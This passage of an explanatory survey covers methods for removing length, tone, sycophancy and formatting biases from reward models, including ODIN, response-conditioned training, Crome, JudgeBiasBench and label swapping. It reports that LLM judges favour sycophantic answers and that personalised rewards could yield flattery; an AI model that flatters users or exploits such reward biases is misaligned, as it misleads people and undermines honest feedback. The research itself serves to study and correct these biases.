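An early correction, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gives the reward model two outputs instead of one. One should measure quality and the other length. Their sum has to predict raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, while an extra loss pushes the two apart:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

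Training minimizes this loss, so the length output comes to correlate with length while the quality output does not. Another term discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality score alone. Arena's regression-based style control similarly estimates the effect of style in order to remove it.

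On a test set of rated conversations, score and length had a rank correlation of 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality output. The quality output predicted 69.2% of raters' choices, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

The correction was less complete than that correlation suggests. The quality output matched the raters' choice 82.4% of the time when they chose the longer answer, but only 45.4% when they chose the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the quality output must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. Length and score can be uncorrelated across a whole dataset even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher. Some of the remaining preference for longer answers may be justified, since they are often more complete.

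A developer could apply the method to tone by replacing length with a classifier's rating of excitement and calculating the correlation from differences between paired answers. The loss would still detect only linear trends, so it could miss a preference for moderate novelty of the kind Berlyne proposed.

The loss can also punish a trait for the company it keeps. Suppose that accuracy and liveliness each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because the more capable models also write in a livelier way. A score equal to accuracy would then have a correlation of 0.4 with liveliness, so the loss discourages it. The closest score with no correlation is

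accuracy − 0.4 × liveliness

If two answers are equally accurate and one is a point duller, this score would make the duller one win 60% of the time. The reward model now penalises liveliness rather than ignoring it. A regression that included accuracy would avoid this, because it would compare answers of equal accuracy.

### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that separating quality from length makes little sense when the user has asked for a particular length. They propose comparing one answer under two prompts, instead of two answers to one prompt as ordinary labels do.

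Suppose a rater preferred a 120-word explanation of rainbows to an 80-word one. The method adds two comparisons:

- The 120-word answer should score higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with "in 50 words or less" added, because it breaks that limit.
- The 80-word answer should score higher with "in 100 words or less" added than under the original prompt, because it meets that limit.

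The loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the prompts:

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, winner) − r(prompt + broken limit, winner)) − λ log σ(r(prompt + met limit, loser) − r(prompt, loser))

Here σ converts a difference in logits into a probability, and λ balances the two parts. The reward model also trains on the original labels. Cai and colleagues reasoned that a model that explicitly learns what length is and when it matters will stop using it as a hidden sign of quality. This is a hypothesis about how the model learns, and the formula doesn't guarantee it.

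To test the new method, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that the better one was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Six ordinary reward models chose the better answer only 54% to 61% of the time. *ODIN*'s method reached 56% to 68%, but did worse than the ordinary model in one of the six cases. The new method reached 70% to 73%. When the team trained a small language model on rewards from one of the new method's models, its answers were on average less than half as long as with the ordinary reward (277 against 597), and an automatic judge rated them better.

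Both kinds of added comparison were necessary, because leaving out either one removed most of the benefit. A model trained on only the first kind learned to lower the score whenever there was a length limit, even if the answer met it.

Tone fits this design well. Adding "answer in a calm, neutral voice" to the prompt should lower the score of an excited winning answer and raise the score of a flat losing one. Cai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) point out that building the length comparisons requires no other language model, since a program can count words. A developer working on tone would need a classifier or human readers to decide whether an answer is calm. For novelty, the instruction might be "tell me something I probably don't know", and whether an answer complies depends on what the person asking already knows.

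The method trains a reward model to score responses according to instructions about tone, but most users give none. The developer has to hope that the training generalizes to prompts without such instructions, as it seems to have done for length.

### An excited answer and its flat twin

A third family of corrections rewrites answers so that only one thing changes. Suppose a user asks how far away the Moon is. A flat answer might be:

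"On average, the Moon is about 384,000 km away, and light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that distance."

An excited answer might be:

"Wow! On average, the Moon is about 384,000 km away, and light amazingly covers that in about 1.3 seconds!"

Both contain the same facts and both are 19 words long. If the developer wants excitement to make no difference on a question like this, the label for this pair should be a tie. One way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each answer:

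loss = −½ log σ(*d*) − ½ log σ(−*d*)

where *d* is the excited answer's score minus the flat one's. The loss is smallest when *d* is zero, so the model learns to score the two alike.

Ties alone could teach a reward model to give everything the same score, so it also needs pairs that differ in accuracy. Suppose a wrong version of each answer gives the time as 1.3 minutes. The full set of labels would be:

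| Pair | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Flat and correct, excited and correct | Tie |
| Flat and correct, flat and wrong | Correct answer wins |
| Excited and correct, excited and wrong | Correct answer wins |
| Flat and correct, excited and wrong | Correct answer wins |
| Excited and correct, flat and wrong | Correct answer wins |

The last row is easy to leave out, but omitting it can create a new bias. Suppose the reward model adds *a* logits to an answer's score for being correct and *e* for being excited. When the flat, correct answer beats the excited, wrong one, its lead is *a* − *e*, which training can increase by raising *a* or by making *e* negative. In the last row, where the excited, correct answer beats the flat, wrong one, the lead is *a* + *e*, so a negative *e* reduces it. The two leads are equal only when *e* = 0.

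*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method that uses both kinds of pair. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a task, then writes "causal" pairs, in which one of those qualities gets better or worse, and "neutral" pairs, in which only irrelevant traits change. The causal pairs train the reward model to respond to the listed qualities, and the neutral pairs train it to ignore the irrelevant traits. For the Moon question, the list would include accuracy but not excitement.

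*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such pairs. The Bradley–Terry model suits data in which the winning and losing answers to a prompt vary independently of each other. When one answer is an edit of the other, they don't, and the Bradley–Terry model may describe the labels poorly. A developer should therefore check that a correction works on ordinary pairs as well as edited ones.

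### When every label counts against the trait

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewriting to measure and correct biases. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Its sycophantic answers come closest to emotional tone because they combine praise with gushing. One describes the benefits of exercise as "truly amazing" and the user's question as insightful.

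The team had a language model add each trait to an answer and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, which suggests that on average they neither liked nor disliked sycophancy. Three leading language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The human raters, however, had no personal stake in the opinions in the prompts, which were invented.

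To correct the reward models, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner labeled as preferred. After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

The average combines decreases for some traits with increases for others. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to over-correction. Before the training, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. The increases are small given that there were only 100 test pairs per trait,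 but they are consistent with the Moon example, because the trait appeared only in losing answers.

Another limit is that their metric measures disagreement with people, so a reward model that favored excitement exactly as much as raters do would get a perfect score. A developer who thinks raters are wrong to reward excitement in factual answers needs a different test, such as measuring how often the model scores an excited wrong answer above a flat correct one.

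### A correction that names emotional tone

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases, including "sentiment", which they define as a difference in judgement caused by emotional tone instead of factual correctness. Their example pairs a regretful answer that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with one calling it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

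The real test pairs came from HelpSteer3. For traits of style, a language model rewrote the better answer to remove the trait and the worse answer to add it, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. For sentiment, 397 pairs remained. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of a judge's correct choices that become wrong after the rewriting. These are the results for seven reward models:

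| Trait added to the worse answer | Average flip rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive formatting | 36% | 20.4–50.2% |
| Length | 25% | 12.5–38.2% |
| Assertive wording | 18% | 6.3–28.1% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 10.5–20.5% |
| Emotional tone | 10% | 4.7–14.9% |

The reward models responded to emotional tone, but less than to the other four traits. Flip rates for tone varied more among language models that judge by writing out a verdict, from 3.0% for Kimi K2 to 51.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge.

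Some of these flips are probably noise. Rewriting can change a close decision whatever the tone, and a few wrong choices also became right. For the reward model with the lowest flip rate on tone, 288 choices across all the traits went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). For most of the other reward models, the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

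To correct the biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the traits prominently. The reward model had to pick out the good answer from the whole group:

loss = −log [exp(s(good)/τ) / (exp(s(good)/τ) + exp(s(bad)/τ) + Σ exp(s(bad with trait)/τ))]

Here *s* is the score, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. Training on these answers cut the overall flip rate of one small reward model from 30.4% to 12.2%. Of four general test scores, two rose by about three to four points and the others fell by one and four points. Adding four biased answers for each ordinary bad one lowered the flip rate only to 11.3%, and all four general scores fell a little.

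Zhou and colleagues do not report the flip rate for tone alone after training, so the improvement could have come mainly from formatting and length, where there was more to correct.

There are also signs that the reward models learned to penalize the traits instead of ignoring them. A model that ignored them should do about equally well on the original and rewritten pairs. All 18 judges tested at the outset did worse on the rewritten pairs. After the correction, the reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the rewritten ones, and a second model was right on 77.2% and 83.7%. The worse answer carried the trait in about four fifths of the rewritten pairs, so a model that penalized the trait would do better on them. The rewriting could have made some pairs easier in other ways, but that would not explain why every judge did worse on them before the correction. There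 is still no test on pairs like the last row of the Moon table, in which the excited answer is the correct one.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes another method, which adjusts a trained reward model when it scores answers instead of retraining it. Of the biases it covers, the number of exclamation marks is the closest to excitement. That count would include the two in the excited Moon answer but not the word "amazingly", and it would not distinguish a furious answer from a delighted one.

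### Changing the labels

A developer can also edit the preference data instead of changing the training method. In some Arena votes, one model had refused a harmful request and the voter had chosen the model that complied. Movva and colleagues used the refusal trait described earlier to find these pairs, then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where that trait was strongest.

A small reward model trained on the unedited votes picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. It had learned to favour unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, it got 46.2% right. Its score on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error. This result fits the earlier finding that a few hundred biased labels can give a reward model a marked preference for lists, which makes it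 plausible that a thousand could reverse a preference.

The same edit changes leaderboards. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena scores with the swapped votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Anyone who publishes such a ranking has to defend the swapping rule, because it affects the order as much as many real differences between models do.

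Swapping the chosen and rejected answers suits refusals because the developer has a clear view about which answer should have won. Developers seldom have such a view about tone. Suppose cheerful answers win 53 of every 100 comparisons with equally accurate plain ones. Swapping all 53 would make cheerful answers lose every time, a far stronger bias than the original. Swapping three at random would produce an even split, but the developer would have made up three preferences. Giving each cheerful win a weight of 0.89 also balances the totals, since 53 × 0.89 ≈ 47, and doesn't require making up any preferences.

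Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels is easier to defend when fact-checkers have found that a funny or excited preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. The original labels then contradict the purpose of the dataset, whatever the rater's reason for choosing. Finding these cases is slow, since checking two answers by hand can take more than half an hour.

### Finding the trait inside the reward model

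If a reward model shows which traits it responds to, a developer can look for excitement directly. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one called SARM. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva's team used to discover traits, turns the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a small share are active for any answer. The reward is a weighted sum:

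reward = Σ (activity of feature × weight of feature)

GPT-4o described each of SARM's features based on the texts that activated it. To change which answers the model rewards, a developer changes a feature's weight. When the team scaled the weight of one safety-related feature, rewards for safe answers to risky prompts rose, and rewards for other answers hardly changed. The design did not seem to reduce accuracy, since SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every model the team compared it with.

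In principle, a developer could find a feature for warmth or surprise and set its weight to zero, but changing a feature's weight can have unintended effects. In SARM, for example, a feature that GPT-4o labelled "derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight. It responds to advice on hiding under false names, but also to a mild joke in which a bartender calls his customers "a bunch of sausages". If a developer made this weight more negative to discourage insults, the reward model would also penalise some harmless jokes. Developers can catch this with little effort by reading the texts that activate a feature as well as its label.

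### When warmth and surprise belong in the answer

All these methods can reduce a trait's influence, but warmth can be part of a good answer to a grieving person, and surprise can be part of a good story. Zhou and colleagues class emotional tone as irrelevant to the task, which is reasonable for a task like comparing 0.9 with 0.11 but wrong for writing a condolence message.

Suppose raters give a point of warmth 0.5 logits on tax questions and 1.0 on messages about bereavement, and the developer thinks the right values are 0 and 1.0. The table shows how often an answer that is one point warmer, but otherwise equal, would win under different corrections. The numbers are invented:

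| | Tax question | Bereavement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' labels | 62% | 73% |
| What the developer wants | 50% | 73% |
| Warmth removed everywhere | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 logits subtracted everywhere | 50% | 62% |
| Over-correction to −0.4 everywhere | 40% | 40% |

The damage would be hard to see in an ordinary test. If 2% of prompts concern bereavement, and removing the effect of warmth everywhere lowers the reward model's accuracy at picking the better response on those prompts by 23 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only about half a point (0.02 × 23). The developer would see almost the same score from a model that seemed less influenced by tone, and only grieving users would notice the problem.

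The solution is to let the value of warmth depend on the prompt:

reward = accuracy + *w*(prompt) × warmth

Reward models could learn such a function from the labels, but it is doubtful that today's models do. When Cai and colleagues replaced the prompts in their test set with an empty one, six reward models made the same choice as before in 88% to 92% of pairs. With a random unrelated prompt, they did so in 85% to 90%. These were small models trained on one dataset, and larger ones may depend more on the prompt. But Movva and colleagues also found that adding the prompt to their representation of the answers did not help predict raters' choices. They suggest that an answer often reveals what the user asked.

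A reward model that mostly ignores the prompt can't reward warmth only where it is appropriate, such as in replies to bereaved people. To make the model use the prompt, a developer could train it on the same pair of answers under different prompts, with different labels. The flat and excited Moon answers should tie when someone simply asks for the distance. The excited one should win when a teacher wants a line that will thrill a class of seven-year-olds, and lose when an editor wants a sober caption. Because the answers stay the same, the model can fit all three labels only by using the prompt.

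Someone still has to decide which prompts call for warmth. Many call for both accuracy and warmth, such as a widow's question about inheritance tax. Human raters could label the prompts, but they are also the source of the bias. It would help to ask them what tone a prompt calls for before they see any answers, since the answers might influence their judgment.

Novelty is also hard to correct for, because predictability is such a rough measure of it. Work on typicality bias suggests that raters favour predictable text, and the obvious correction is to subtract a multiple of each answer's log-probability from its reward. This could reward incoherence and do nothing for an unfamiliar fact in plain words. Sampling methods that prompt an already trained model for several different answers avoid this risk because they restore variety without changing the reward.

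### Rewards for individual users

Average tastes can hide strong individual ones, as with the Arena voters who split almost evenly over emojis. A personalised reward gives each user their own weight for a trait. Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment, whose raters each judged many conversations. They reused their earlier regression with a separate weight for each rater, and assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution around the group's average. A rater's estimated weight stays close to that average when they have given few labels and moves away from it as they give more.

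Raters disagreed most about whether paragraphs or bulleted lists were better. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Personalising this trait, with 16 conversations from each rater, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy on their other choices by up to 1.1%, a small gain but from a single trait. The team did not personalise political or value-laden traits, to avoid giving people only the opinions they already hold.

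Warmth is reasonable to personalise, because some people find a friendly chatbot engaging and others find it false. Personalising agreement is not reasonable, because a user who always votes for the answer that takes their side would get flattery. Ordinary votes make the two preferences hard to separate, since warm answers often also agree with the user. A developer who personalises warmth should therefore estimate how much each user values it from pairs of answers that take the same position, and check that the warmer setting doesn't make answers less accurate.

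Weights fitted to each user still need to vary with the prompt. Someone who wants crisp answers at work may want comfort after a funeral, and a weight averaged over both occasions would suit neither. Estimating a separate weight for each user and kind of prompt would take far more labels than most users provide.

### Biases that nobody has named

Most of these corrections require somebody to think of the trait first. Nobody at OpenAI would have listed "mentions goblins" as a bias before the models started doing it. Methods that discover traits from the data help, but they work best on traits that are common in the dataset, and a rare trait can still spread during training.

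One of Crome's techniques works without identifying the confounds in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* builds some of its neutral pairs by attaching two answers to a question that neither addresses. Both answers are useless for that question, so the reward model should score them equally. If it prefers one, the reason must be something other than how well the answer serves the user, such as warmth, length or novelty. Training on these pairs discourages all such preferences at once. The model can still learn that warmth matters in a reply to a bereaved user, because that answer fits the prompt.

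The method can't remove every bias, because a reward model could learn to ignore charm in irrelevant answers but still reward it in relevant ones. A developer can also use the same method to look for biases, by scoring thousands of pairs of answers under unrelated prompts and reading the answers that win by the widest margins.

Even this search would miss habits that become tiresome only through repetition, unless the reward model's input also included what the user had already read.
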